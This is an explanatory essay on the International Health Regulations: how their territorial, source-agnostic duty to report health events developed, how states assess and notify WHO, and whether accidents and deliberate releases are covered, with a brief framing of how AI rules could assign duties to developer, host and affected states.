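# Territorial, source-agnostic duties in the International Health Regulations, and whether AI rules could work the same way

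## What are the International Health Regulations, and whom do they bind?

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how states detect, report and respond to outbreaks and other health dangers. States report to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health. Its assembly of member states, the World Health Assembly, adopted the present Regulations in 2005 and has amended them since. The Regulations now have 197 parties, nearly every state in the world.

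The International Health Regulations centre on a duty to report. When something happens on a state's territory that may become an international health emergency, that state must assess it and tell WHO. The duty is territorial because it falls on the state where the event happens, whoever caused it. It is also source-agnostic because it applies whatever the cause, which may be an animal virus, a laboratory accident, an attack or something nobody has yet identified. The territorial part goes back to the nineteenth century, while the source-agnostic part dates from 2005.

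### Reporting by list, 1851 to 2003

European governments first met to negotiate over disease in Paris in 1851. Cholera had repeatedly swept the continent, each country quarantined ships and travellers under its own rules, and merchants paid for the delays. The first treaty to enter into force came in 1892 and dealt with quarantine on the Suez Canal. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, shows that for over a century the conventions that followed required states to tell each other about outbreaks of certain diseases on their own territories and to keep restrictions on trade and travel within limits that science could justify.

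International negotiations in 1851 dealt with cholera, plague and yellow fever, and these diseases remained on the agenda afterward. Europeans and North Americans thought of all three as foreign, and the conventions mostly served to keep them out with as little disruption to trade as possible. Typhus and smallpox, which had long been common in Europe, were added to the main convention only in 1926. Two years earlier, the American republics had agreed on a longer list that included influenza and polio. In 1951 WHO replaced twelve of the old agreements with the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered the original three diseases plus smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. WHO renamed the text the International Health Regulations in 1969. By 1981, when the Assembly removed smallpox following its eradication, the list was back to the original three.

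A list of this kind does not cover a new disease until the Assembly adds it. The Assembly could do so at any time, but its most prominent change to the list was to remove a disease. When HIV spread around the world in the 1980s, no state had to report cases to WHO. Officials considered adding HIV but, as Fidler recounts, decided against it, partly because a longer list seemed a weak answer to the epidemic and partly because states were not reporting the diseases already on it. Public health officials turned to human rights law instead.

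States also broke the old rules, a separate problem that changing the list could not have fixed. They routinely failed to report outbreaks they had a duty to report, and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on neighbours that did report. WHO could do little about unreported outbreaks because the rules limited its surveillance to information that governments chose to send. Fidler (2004), in *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, counts this among the main weaknesses of the old text.

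The Assembly ordered a revision in 1995, but work moved slowly until SARS, a severe and previously unknown respiratory disease, broke out in 2003. The old Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require a government with SARS patients to notify WHO. In Fidler's account, they were legally irrelevant to SARS. Within months of the outbreak, the Assembly asked for a finished draft in time for its 2005 meeting.

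The text it adopted that year no longer limited the duty to diseases on the list. "Disease" now covers any medical condition that seriously harms people or could do so, "irrespective of origin or source". States must assess events, which the Regulations define as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A duty used to arise once doctors had diagnosed a listed disease. Now a cluster of unexplained deaths can be enough, if it passes a test of seriousness, novelty and likely spread set out in an annex.

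### Binding unless a state opts out

WHO regulations bind every member that does not object in time, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that expressly consent to it. Under Articles 21 and 22 of WHO's constitution, the Assembly adopts the text, the Director-General (WHO's chief executive) notifies the members, and the period for objecting begins. For the 2005 Regulations, a state had 18 months to reject the text or enter a reservation, meaning an exemption from part of it. A late rejection had no effect. The Regulations entered into force in 2007, 24 months after the notification.

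A reservation must also be compatible with the object and purpose of the Regulations. If a third of the other states object to it, the matter can go to the Assembly, which can refuse the reservation by majority vote. Amendments follow the same opt-out procedure with shorter deadlines. Under a change the Assembly made in 2022, states have ten months to reject an amendment, which takes effect after twelve. A state that rejects an amendment remains bound by the earlier text and can withdraw its rejection at any time.

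States outside WHO may join the Regulations by notifying their acceptance, so the Regulations have more parties than WHO has members. Palestine became the 197th party in December 2025.

### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

The Assembly adopted the largest set of amendments so far on 1 June 2024, in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025. They created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. They also added equity and solidarity to the guiding principles, gave WHO tasks in securing fair access to medicines and vaccines, and set up a mechanism to coordinate funding.

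A new committee of all the parties is meant to help states carry out the Regulations, but it has no power to punish them. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, a briefing for the Third World Network, reported that the committee's first meeting would run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. They warned that the committee's draft terms of reference would weaken the states' oversight.

Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the package of amendments the most significant reform since the Regulations were new. That is fair for equity and finance, but the duty to report changed very little. The Assembly did not amend Article 7, which requires states to share information on unexpected events "irrespective of origin or source". The amendments do make an event's cause matter again in one place, since only a communicable disease can count as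 a pandemic emergency. A chemical or radiological event can still reach the older level of alert, the public health emergency of international concern.

Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them did so because their constitutions require parliament to approve new international obligations first, and ten months was too short for that. In Germany, for example, the Basic Law requires a ratifying act, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, mostly fears for national sovereignty. The American rejection, announced in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International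 Health Regulations* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025, a day before the window closed.

The amended text has since come into force for Germany. *Update from the World Health Organization*, by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, gives a count from after Palestine's accession, with the amended text in force for 184 of the 197 parties and Germany no longer among the exceptions. Nine others had the text as it stood after the 2022 amendments. The last four, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia, had rejected the 2022 change, so the older, longer deadlines still applied to them. Of these four, only the Netherlands had also rejected the 2024 amendments. For the other three, the 2024 amendments were due to take effect on 19 September 2026 unless those states rejected them within the longer period they had to do so.

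All 197 parties must report events on their own territory, whatever the cause and whichever version of the Regulations binds them. These differences therefore matter less for the duty to report than headlines about rejection suggested.

The United States is the doubtful case because the validity of its withdrawal from WHO is disputed. It gave notice in January 2025, and CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) declared the exit complete a year later. The drafters of WHO's constitution deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, according to a report by the Director-General that Health Policy Watch describes. The United States reserved a right to leave when it joined in 1948, but Congress made that right conditional on payment of the country's dues, and Just Security puts the unpaid amount at $133 million or more. WHO referred the question to its Executive Board and then to the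 May 2026 Assembly.

If the exit is void, the United States remains a member and its duties under the Regulations continue. If the exit is valid, the answer is less clear, but the better reading seems to be that leaving WHO does not by itself end the duty to report. The Regulations have always allowed states outside WHO to be parties, and no article releases a member that leaves. The only exit clause, in Article 64, is for non-member parties, and it requires a separate notice to the Director-General that takes effect after six months. This reading also matches WHO's practice. Shideed and Barragán Montes still list the United States as a party, under the text without the 2024 amendments. A government that has left WHO could argue instead that the Regulations bound it only through its membership, and that its duties ended when the membership did.

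### Which state must act, and does the cause matter?

The history above mixes two separate questions: which state bears the duty, and whether the duty depends on the cause. The duty can fall on the state where the event happens, as under the Regulations, or on the state from whose territory, facilities or companies the danger comes, which makes the duty source-based. A rule may cover only certain named causes, or it may cover any cause. The answers to the two questions combine in four ways.

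| | Only named causes count | Any cause counts |
|---|---|---|
| **The state where the event happens must act** | Under the 1951 rules, a state with cholera in one of its ports reports it, but a state with an unknown pneumonia need not. | Under the 2005 Regulations, a state with a cluster of unexplained pneumonia reports it before anyone knows what it is. |
| **The state where the danger originates must act** | Under the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, a state whose reactor leaks radiation across a border warns the others. | Under a rule for a shared river, the upstream state warns its neighbours of any sudden danger that starts on its side, whether a flood or a factory spill. |

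The state of origin and the state of the event are often the same at first. If a virus escapes from a laboratory and infects people in the same city, that country must report under either a territorial or a source-based rule. If a traveller then carries the virus abroad and starts a second outbreak, a territorial rule requires the second country to report as well, although it did nothing to cause the danger. Under a source-based rule only the first country has a duty, and if nobody has traced the virus to the laboratory, other states cannot tell which government should have warned them. A source-based duty can be written to cover every cause, as in the river example, but it is easy to apply only where the origin is obvious. A territorial duty avoids that difficulty, but it places the work on whichever state the danger reaches, including states with little money or skill to do it.

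An autonomous AI system, meaning one that acts toward a goal without a person approving each step, may involve three different states from the start. The developer state is where the company or group that built the system is established, the host state is where the computers running it are located, and the affected state is where its actions cause harm. For example, a system built by a company in one country could run on rented servers in a second and shut down a hospital's records in a third.

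## What must a state do when an event is detected on its territory?

Under Article 1, a potential for disease counts as an event, so an event can begin before anyone is ill, such as when a chemical tank bursts above a town's water supply. The danger must be to people, so the Regulations cover a flood that contaminates drinking water but not one that only ruins crops.

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the amended text in full. States that rejected the 2024 amendments follow the same steps within the same time limits, but their older text has "may" in two places where the amended text has "should".

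### From the hospital to the health ministry

Annex 1 sets out the minimum abilities, called core capacities, that every state must build to prevent, detect, assess, report and respond to events. Local health workers must be able to spot illness or death above the normal level for the time and place, anywhere in the country, and immediately report all the essential facts they have. Officials at the intermediate level, usually a province or district, confirm the report and immediately judge whether the event is urgent. An event is urgent if its impact is serious, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread. They report urgent events to national officials, who must be able to assess each report within 48 hours.

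Article 5 gives a state five years to build these capacities, counted from the day the Regulations enter into force for it. A state with a justified need and a plan can get two more years, and in exceptional circumstances the Director-General can grant up to another two.

The annex gives no number of hours for the local and intermediate levels, so the 48 hours presumably start when the report reaches the national level. The annex also requires only that a state be *able* to meet this limit, but WHO's *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, a short guide for governments, applies it to every assessment of an urgent event. A WHO compilation of proposals (2023) shows that India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States wanted to write a 48-hour limit into Article 6 itself, counted from when the national office has the information. The Assembly adopted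 Article 6 without this limit.

That omission matters because the better-known 24-hour limit for notifying WHO, in Article 6, runs only from the end of the assessment. A government that takes a week to assess an event and notifies WHO the next morning meets that limit. It falls short of Annex 1 instead, where the wording is weaker.

### The decision instrument

National officials assess an event with the decision instrument in Annex 2, which first sorts events by what is known about them. The state must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS directly to WHO, whatever the context.

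Officials must always apply a four-question test to a longer list of diseases: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg), and diseases that particularly concern one country or region, among them meningococcal disease, dengue and Rift Valley fever. Under the old Regulations a state had to report cholera automatically, but now it must notify WHO of an outbreak only if the outbreak passes the test.

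The state asks the same four questions about any other event of potential international concern, including events "of unknown causes or sources". Each question has sub-questions, and a "yes" to any of them makes the main answer "yes".

| Main question | Sub-questions, with some of the annex's examples |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Are cases or deaths numerous for the place, time or population? Could the impact become high, for instance because health staff are falling ill or a toxic material is spreading? Does the state need outside help? |
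| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is it unusual, for instance because the agent is unknown, the source or route is unknown or unusual, or the illness is more severe than expected? Is it unexpected, for instance because the state had eliminated the disease or never reported it before? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Is there a link to similar events in other states? Could something carry the agent across a border, such as a recent traveller or a polluted river? |
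| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Have similar events led to restrictions before? Is the suspected source food, water or other goods that have crossed a border? Did the event happen at an international gathering or in a busy tourist area? Have foreign officials or international media asked about it? |

The state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the main questions. Otherwise it need not notify WHO yet, but must reassess the event when it learns more. The examples are not binding, so officials have a good deal of discretion.

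States must report many events that fall well short of a public health emergency of international concern, which is an extraordinary event that the Director-General finds to be a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and that may need a coordinated response. In 2010, lead dust from informal gold mining killed more than 400 children in Nigeria. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) and chemical events* (2015), a guide that applies the instrument to real poisonings, answers "yes" on seriousness and unusualness for this case and "no" on spread and restrictions. Two "yes" answers are enough, so the event was notifiable even though the lead posed no significant risk of spreading abroad. The guide gives four "yes" answers for a cough syrup that contained the industrial solvent diethylene glycol and killed at least 100 people in Panama in 2006.

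Under Article 6, the decision instrument determines which events "may constitute" an international emergency. A state must therefore report even a poisoning with no risk of international spread if it meets the instrument's criteria. As a result, reports are far more common than declarations. *IHR Operational Processes* (Hamblion, 2023), a presentation by a WHO official, counts nearly 5,000 reported events since 2007 and seven declared emergencies, or about one declaration for every 700 events.

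The 2024 amendments did not change the four questions or the threshold of two. They added to the part of the instrument on unlisted events a specific mention of clusters of severe acute respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause". The purpose was to improve detection and reporting of unknown SARS-like outbreaks, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. States already had to apply the questions to such clusters, because the earlier version, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, covered events of unknown cause in general. The addition does not put the clusters among the diseases that a state must always notify, so it serves mostly as a reminder to officials who might otherwise wait for a diagnosis.

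### Notifying WHO, with or without a known cause

Under Article 6, a state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as notifiable, by the fastest means it has. The notification goes through the national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and includes any health measures the state has already taken. If the event concerns the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example after a radiation leak, WHO must inform that agency immediately. The 2024 amendments extended this rule to other international organisations.

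States organise this work differently within these limits. The UK government's protocol for its focal point, *International Health Regulations 2005* (2025), gives the role to the UK Health Security Agency. The agency first assesses the event with disease experts. It then has 24 hours to write the notification, get the health department's approval and send it to WHO. For the four diseases that must always be reported to WHO, the 24 hours start when a laboratory confirms the case, though the agency may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO earlier. In Canada, federal and provincial experts assess the event together, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*.

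After the first message, the state must keep WHO up to date. Article 6 lists what the updates should contain "where possible": case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the number of cases and deaths, the conditions that affect the spread, and the measures in use. The state must report only the information available to it, so a government that does not know the source must still report the rest.

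Article 7 applies when a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may become an international emergency. The state must then give WHO all relevant public health information, "irrespective of origin or source", and the duties in Article 6 apply in full. The article overlaps with Article 6, but its wording on source means that a government cannot withhold case numbers or laboratory results because it has not traced the outbreak, or because it has traced it to something embarrassing. States disagree about how far the article covers deliberate releases.

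An unknown cause makes notification more likely, because the annex lists an unknown agent, source or route as an example of an unusual event. A state facing unexplained deaths can therefore answer "yes" to one of the annex's questions almost from the start, and needs only one more "yes" before it must notify.

An early version of the test, the undated *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, gave the cause a larger role. It included a sub-question on whether the event was known or suspected to result from an intentional or accidental release of a chemical, radiological or biological agent, and a "yes" would have automatically made the event unusual. The final instrument has no such question. Its nearest equivalent is an example under the first main question, on the spread of hazardous materials "occurring naturally or otherwise". A government can therefore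 complete the test without taking a position on whether anyone was to blame. The disadvantage is that officials need some other ground for finding a known release unusual.

Sometimes officials lack the facts to answer the four questions. Article 8 says that the state should then keep WHO informed through the focal point and consult it on suitable measures, and that it can ask WHO to help assess the evidence. Before 2024 the article said that a state "may" do this. "Should" is firmer, but still weaker than the "shall" in Articles 6 and 7. States can also consult WHO in this way about events that officials have assessed and found not to be notifiable.

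### When WHO hears from someone else

WHO can look into an event without waiting for the government concerned to report it. Article 5 requires WHO to look for events itself, and Article 9 allows it to use reports from other sources, such as the press, doctors or other governments. In an average month, according to Hamblion, WHO staff scan some 60,000 pieces of information, pick out 1,000 relevant signals and identify about 35 new events.

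WHO must check such a report with the state where the event is said to be happening before it takes any action. It must tell that state what the report contains, and may keep the source confidential only when it has good reason to. Under Article 10, the state then has 24 hours to reply to or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has on the status of the event. This reply, called verification, does not depend on the decision instrument, so a state must answer even if it has not finished its assessment.

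WHO must also offer to help the state assess the danger and the measures against it. This help can include sending experts to the site. The state can decline, and no provision allows WHO to send investigators without its consent. If the state declines, WHO "may" share what it knows with other states under the older text. Under the amended Article 10, it "should" do so when the size of the risk justifies it, while taking the state's views into account.

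### Who else learns of the event, and who declares an emergency

A government that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourism, and Article 11 gives it some protection. WHO needs the state's agreement to make a notification or consultation generally available to other states, unless the Director-General has declared an emergency or WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally. WHO also doesn't need agreement if control measures are unlikely to stop the spread, if the state lacks the means to carry them out, or if the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls. It must still consult the state before sharing the information. It may also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

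The restriction does not cover what WHO has learned from the press or other unofficial sources. A government that reports early therefore has more control over who hears the details than one that stays silent and is found out. This gives governments some reason to report early, but it may not be enough. WHO's Review Committee, a group of experts who examined the proposed amendments in 2023, accepted that disincentives to reporting remain.

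When sharing is allowed, WHO sends a draft to the state concerned to check for accuracy, then posts the information on a secure website for focal points. WHO publishes notices for the public separately as Disease Outbreak News.

Under Article 12, the Director-General has the power to declare an emergency. If the Director-General thinks an event amounts to one, he or she consults the states where it is happening. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, what temporary measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing the committee's views on whether there is an emergency. The state concerned can therefore argue and briefly delay the decision, but it cannot veto it. The factors to weigh are the information from the states, the decision instrument, the committee's advice, the scientific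 evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic; they do not include blame or origin.

### Risks abroad and events in several countries

Articles 6 to 8 cover events on a state's own territory, and Article 9(2) adds a smaller duty about risks elsewhere. A state that receives evidence of a health risk outside its territory must inform WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable", if the risk could cause disease to spread internationally. This duty applies only when the evidence is human cases, disease carriers such as mosquitoes, or contaminated goods that have crossed a border. If a spy agency intercepts a message about an outbreak abroad but no patient, insect or cargo has crossed a border, Article 9(2) does not require its government to tell WHO.

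Governments sometimes describe the duty more broadly than the article does. The UK government's protocol, for example, describes informing WHO whenever a state believes that an event with international implications is occurring abroad, which may be good practice but is more than the article requires. The article also requires much less than Article 6, since the reporting state does not have to apply the decision instrument to another country's outbreak or keep sending case numbers. WHO takes the information to the country where the risk seems to be, and that country has to verify it.

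When one event spreads over several territories, each state must assess and notify the part on its own territory. No article excuses a state because its neighbour has already reported or because the outbreak began elsewhere. The neighbour's report makes a second notification more likely, since a link to similar events in other states counts as a "yes" to the question about international spread. A state that diagnoses an infected traveller may have to report both the case on its own territory under Article 6 and the risk abroad under Article 9(2), though a single message could presumably cover both.

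The 2024 amendments made the wording of Article 12 less tied to where an event began. The article used to have the Director-General consult the state in whose territory the event "arises", which could suggest a single country of origin. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended text, which refers to the state or states where the event "is occurring". When an outbreak has crossed a border, all the countries with cases therefore have a claim to be consulted, and nobody first has to establish where it started.

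### One cluster, hour by hour

Suppose that over the first weekend of May a hospital in a port city admits nine adults with sudden, severe lung failure, and two of them die. The usual tests do not identify a cause, and the doctors do not know whether it is an infection.

| Time | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 4 May, 09:00 | The doctors report the cluster to local health officials, who pass it to the province at once. | Annex 1 |
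| Monday, 18:00 | The province has confirmed the report and judged it urgent. The health ministry receives it, and the 48 hours for assessment begin. | Annex 1 |
| Tuesday 5 May, 12:00 | WHO staff see a local news story and ask the focal point to verify it. | Articles 9 and 10 |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | The ministry finishes its assessment with two "yes" answers. The 24 hours for notification begin. | Article 6, Annex 2 |
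| Wednesday 6 May, 12:00 | The time for answering WHO's request runs out. | Article 10 |
| Wednesday, 18:00 | The time for notifying WHO runs out. | Article 6 |
| Thursday 7 May, 14:00 | Doctors in a second country find the same illness in a sailor who left the port on Sunday. That country starts its own assessment and has until 14:00 on Friday to tell WHO about the risk abroad, as far as practicable. | Articles 6 and 9(2) |
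| Saturday 9 May, 09:00 | The Director-General, who thinks this may be an international emergency, consults both governments. They have until 09:00 on Monday to reach agreement. | Article 12 |

The ministry can easily answer "yes" to two of the questions. The impact is serious, because nine cases and two deaths are many for one hospital in one weekend, and the event is unusual, because the agent is unknown. The ministry can leave the questions on spread and restrictions open on Tuesday, because two "yes" answers are enough.

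The ministry in this example works quickly. If it had used all the time allowed, it would have finished its assessment at 18:00 on Wednesday and notified WHO by 18:00 on Thursday. That is 72 hours after the report reached the ministry and 81 hours after the doctors first raised the alarm. Because of the news story, it would still have had to answer by noon on Wednesday, 30 hours before the notification deadline.

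Investigators might find the cause a month later. It could be a new virus from an animal market, a germ that escaped from a research laboratory in the city, or a poisonous chemical in a product added to humidifiers. The steps in the table would be the same in each case, because nobody knew the cause at the time and no step depended on it. The state would add the finding to its updates under Article 6.

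The test is harder if the ministry already knows the cause on Tuesday. Some answers then have different justifications, and some may change.

| | New animal virus | Laboratory accident | Poisonous product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | The state with the patients | The state with the patients | The state with the patients |
| **Time limits** | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | The same | The same |
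| **Serious?** | Yes, nine cases and two deaths | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
| **Unusual or unexpected?** | Yes, no one has reported the virus before | Yes, a laboratory is an unusual source | Yes, such lung failure is unusual in these patients |
| **Risk of international spread?** | Yes, if it passes between people and a patient has travelled | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the product has crossed a border |
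| **Risk of restrictions?** | Yes, if similar outbreaks led to them before | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the product is an import or export |
| **Source to report in updates** | The virus and the suspected animals | The germ and the laboratory | The chemical and the product |
| **Highest possible alert** | Pandemic emergency | Pandemic emergency, if the germ is communicable | Public health emergency of international concern |

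The state must notify WHO in all three cases. The poisoning closely resembles a real episode in the Republic of Korea, where humidifier sterilisers caused 17 cases of lung disease in 2011. In WHO's guide to chemical events, the answers for that episode are "yes" on seriousness and unusualness and "unknown" on spread and restrictions. The ministry gave the same answers on Tuesday for an illness it could not explain.

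Of the three events, the laboratory accident has the weakest case for notification under the instrument. If the escaped germ already makes people in the city ill every year, and the cases look like the usual ones, only the unusual source supports a "yes" to the second question. The annex gives an unusual source as an example, but the examples are not binding, so a reluctant official could answer "no". The state would then have to notify only if there was also a significant risk of spread or restrictions. The early draft's sub-question on releases would have prevented this.

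The disease can matter more than how the patient caught it. If the laboratory's germ were the SARS virus, the ministry would skip the four questions and notify WHO of the first case, as it would if the patient had caught SARS from an animal.

If a factory in a third country made the humidifier product, that country may have a duty too. A contaminated batch in its warehouses creates a potential for disease, so it counts as an event there, and the government must assess it once officials detect it. This duty depends on the batch being on the country's territory. If the factory has shipped everything abroad and no danger remains at home, the government has nothing to assess under Article 6, but Article 9(2) still applies if it receives evidence that its exports are making people ill elsewhere.

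## Do the duties cover accidents and deliberate releases as well as natural outbreaks?

The better reading of the text is that the duties cover all three. A state must assess a laboratory leak or a poison gas attack under the same articles as an influenza outbreak, and report it if it meets the same test. However, the Regulations never mention attacks. Earlier drafts did, and governments argued for more than a year over whether to keep the reference. They removed it in May 2005, and the United States and Iran have since drawn opposite conclusions from its removal.

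### The drafts of 2004

WHO began to widen the scope of the Regulations before SARS. A provisional draft of 1998 would have had states report syndromes (sets of symptoms) instead of named diseases. This did poorly in field tests, partly because nobody could link a syndrome to preset rules for controlling its spread, and WHO had dropped it by February 2001. It proposed instead that states report every public health risk of urgent international concern. The progress report containing that proposal also suggested that WHO's outbreak network could supply information on chemical, nuclear and environmental risks, which Fidler sees as the first sign of a scope beyond infectious disease. The Assembly backed this approach in May 2002, in a resolution whose title names natural occurrence, accidental release and deliberate use.

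The first full draft, of January 2004, defined disease as a harmful illness "caused by biological, chemical or radiological sources". Fidler, writing that April, thought fears about weapons of mass destruction had influenced this wording. A separate provision on attacks, draft Article 41, would have required a state with evidence that someone had intentionally released a biological, chemical or radiological agent on its territory to give WHO all relevant public health information, materials and samples, so that WHO could verify the release and respond to it.

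A duty to hand over samples after a suspected attack was sensitive because it could look like weapons inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on a protocol to strengthen it had recently failed. Whelan's *Negotiating the International Health Regulations* (2008) lists the convention's shortcomings among the problems that the question of scope brought into the health talks. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2005), the Harvard Sussex Program's journal on chemical and biological arms control, likewise noted that the article containing this duty could have involved WHO in verification.

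WHO held regional meetings on the draft between March and July 2004, and 39 states also sent written comments, according to WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004). Some governments accepted covering events of biological or unknown origin but wanted more discussion before adding chemical, radiological or deliberate ones. Several worried about overlap with existing treaties and asked for a list of those treaties, according to WHO's *Examen et approbation des amendements proposés au Règlement sanitaire international* (2004). Others saw a practical need for the wider scope. A paper by the WHO Regional Office for Africa called the threat of accidental or intentional release a reality that the revision had to address.

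WHO commissioned a legal study, which found few possible conflicts with other treaties. Fidler was its main author, so his later view that the overlaps were manageable is not independent evidence. WHO changed the provisions in question, added duties to coordinate with other organisations, and kept the wide scope. The article on intentional releases became Article 45 in the next draft, dated September 2004.

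### From square brackets to Article 7

At the first negotiating session, in November 2004, the United States proposed amendments to Article 45 and wanted the Regulations to include such a duty. Brazil proposed deleting the article, as did Iran, on behalf of all WHO members in the Eastern Mediterranean region.

Mary Whelan, the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, then wrote a compromise text, which WHO issued on 24 January 2005 as *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations*. She put six matters in square brackets, which usually mark wording that states have not agreed on. Three of them concerned scope: the definition of disease, the definition of a public health risk, and Article 45, on suspected intentional releases. She said she had left out proposals on which agreement seemed unlikely, so she presumably still saw some chance for Article 45.

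Ten South American states, including Brazil, commented on her text after meeting in Montevideo and again asked for the article to be deleted. They argued that the Regulations would already cover an intentional release that posed an international health risk, so a separate article had no justification. Their objection to special treatment for attacks assumed that the general duty already covered them.

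In February an expert group made good progress on the decision instrument, but the political problem of events that did not occur naturally remained unresolved. The second session ended on 27 February without a final text. When negotiators met again on 12 May, Whelan counted this problem among three groups of issues still open. They finished on 14 May, nine days before the Assembly adopted the Regulations.

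| Text | Definition of disease | Intentional releases |
|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Names biological, chemical and radiological sources | Article 41: share information, materials and samples |
| September 2004 | Still names the three kinds of agent | Article 45: a similar duty, which Brazil and Iran want to delete |
| January 2005 | Names the three kinds of agent, all in brackets | Article 45, in brackets |
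| May 2005 | Any illness or medical condition that could do significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source" | No mention; Article 7 covers unexpected or unusual events "irrespective of origin or source" |

The negotiators replaced a list of sources with a phrase that covers all of them. They also dropped the duty to hand over materials and samples, so Article 7 requires only "public health information". This was a loss for the governments that had wanted the article, because a laboratory abroad may need a sample to identify an unfamiliar agent, and the state that holds it can refuse to share it without breaking Article 7.

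The trigger also changed. Under the old article, a government had to give WHO more once it had evidence of an attack. It would have had to decide whether its evidence was good enough, and sending the samples would have made that decision public. Under Article 7, a government can send the same case numbers and laboratory results without deciding whether there was an attack.

Fidler reasonably calls the drafting awkward, because Article 7 seems to add nothing to the duty to notify in Article 6. The overlap is easier to understand if Article 7 is read as what remained of Article 45 after the negotiators removed every word about intent.

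### The American reading and Iran's objection

On the day of adoption, the United States declared that the Regulations covered all health threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It repeated this in a formal "understanding" when it accepted the Regulations. In an understanding, a state records how it reads a text, and other states need not share that reading. The United States reads the duty to notify WHO of potential emergencies as covering biological, chemical and radioactive materials, even when they are released deliberately. It based this reading on the definitions, Articles 6 and 7, and the decision instrument.

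Iran objected after WHO circulated the American statement in January 2007. It said most of the states at the talks had "categorically rejected" writing this interpretation into the Regulations. According to Iran, they had wanted to avoid confusion about each state's obligations and to keep WHO from duplicating the work of other organisations. Iran cited Articles 6 and 14 as addressing these concerns and said it did not consider the American understanding legally binding.

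Under the general law of treaties, a reader starts with the ordinary meaning of the words in context and turns to the negotiations mainly to confirm that meaning or settle a doubt. The wording of the Regulations supports the United States' position. They define disease irrespective of its origin or source, and their definition of an event includes any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, which covers both a burst tank and a bomb. States must report all events that meet the test in Annex 2, and no article makes an exception for accidents or attacks. Fidler also concludes that the American statement is accurate.

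The articles that Iran cited also support the American reading. Article 6 requires WHO to pass nuclear notifications on to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would be pointless if states did not have to notify WHO of nuclear events. Article 14 requires WHO to coordinate with another organisation when notification or response is "primarily within the competence" of that organisation, but it does not release states from their own duty to notify. It also leaves WHO free to give advice and assistance for public health purposes in such cases.

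A government whose reactor leaks may therefore have to notify both the IAEA, under the nuclear treaties, and WHO, under the Regulations. Iran was right that this creates some duplication. The negotiators responded by requiring WHO to coordinate with the other organisations. This is less tidy than giving each kind of accident to a single body, but it avoids a gap when officials do not yet know what kind of accident they have.

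The IAEA clause shows that the Regulations cover more than natural outbreaks, but it does not establish that they cover attacks, since most nuclear emergencies are accidents. The best evidence that they do is Article 7, which replaced an article on intentional releases and applies to events of any origin or source. If that wording excluded intentional releases, Article 7 would have almost no purpose, because Article 6 already covers the other events.

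Iran's account of the negotiations may be correct but incomplete. Many states did reject an explicit provision, but a state can do so because it thinks the provision is unnecessary rather than wrong, and the ten South American states had given that reason in writing. The claim that a majority was opposed is also hard to confirm. The Eastern Mediterranean region and the Montevideo group together made up about thirty of WHO's 192 members at the time, though other states may well have agreed with them in the meetings.

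No other state appears in WHO's record of objections to the American understandings. The European Union's members responded only to a separate reservation, in which the United States said it would carry out its obligations in line with American federalism. Tonga declared that the work it still had to finish included better national reporting of health events "irrespective of their source". Iran's reading therefore has little visible support, though this doesn't prove that other governments accept a duty to report attacks, since a government can stay silent for many reasons.

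WHO has consistently supported the wide scope. In notes explaining its September 2004 draft, it argued that rules limited to infections would weaken the world's ability to assess and respond to grave threats, because the release of a chemical or radioactive agent often shows up first as symptoms, sometimes before anyone knows the cause. It added that the existing treaties on chemical and nuclear accidents were not always comprehensive and did not always deal adequately with health effects. Its later guide to chemical events treats them as covered by the Regulations. WHO had also drafted the article on attacks that the negotiators removed.

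### What a government must share after an attack

The duty to report an attack covers only health information. The Regulations apply only to public health risks, and their definition of a health measure excludes law enforcement and security measures. A government must send WHO the number of patients, their symptoms and the laboratory results, but it does not have to send the names of suspects or the intelligence that led to them. Some facts, such as where an agent was released, matter to both health officials and investigators, and the Regulations have no rule for deciding whether a government must report them. The natural test would be whether doctors elsewhere need the fact to protect people.

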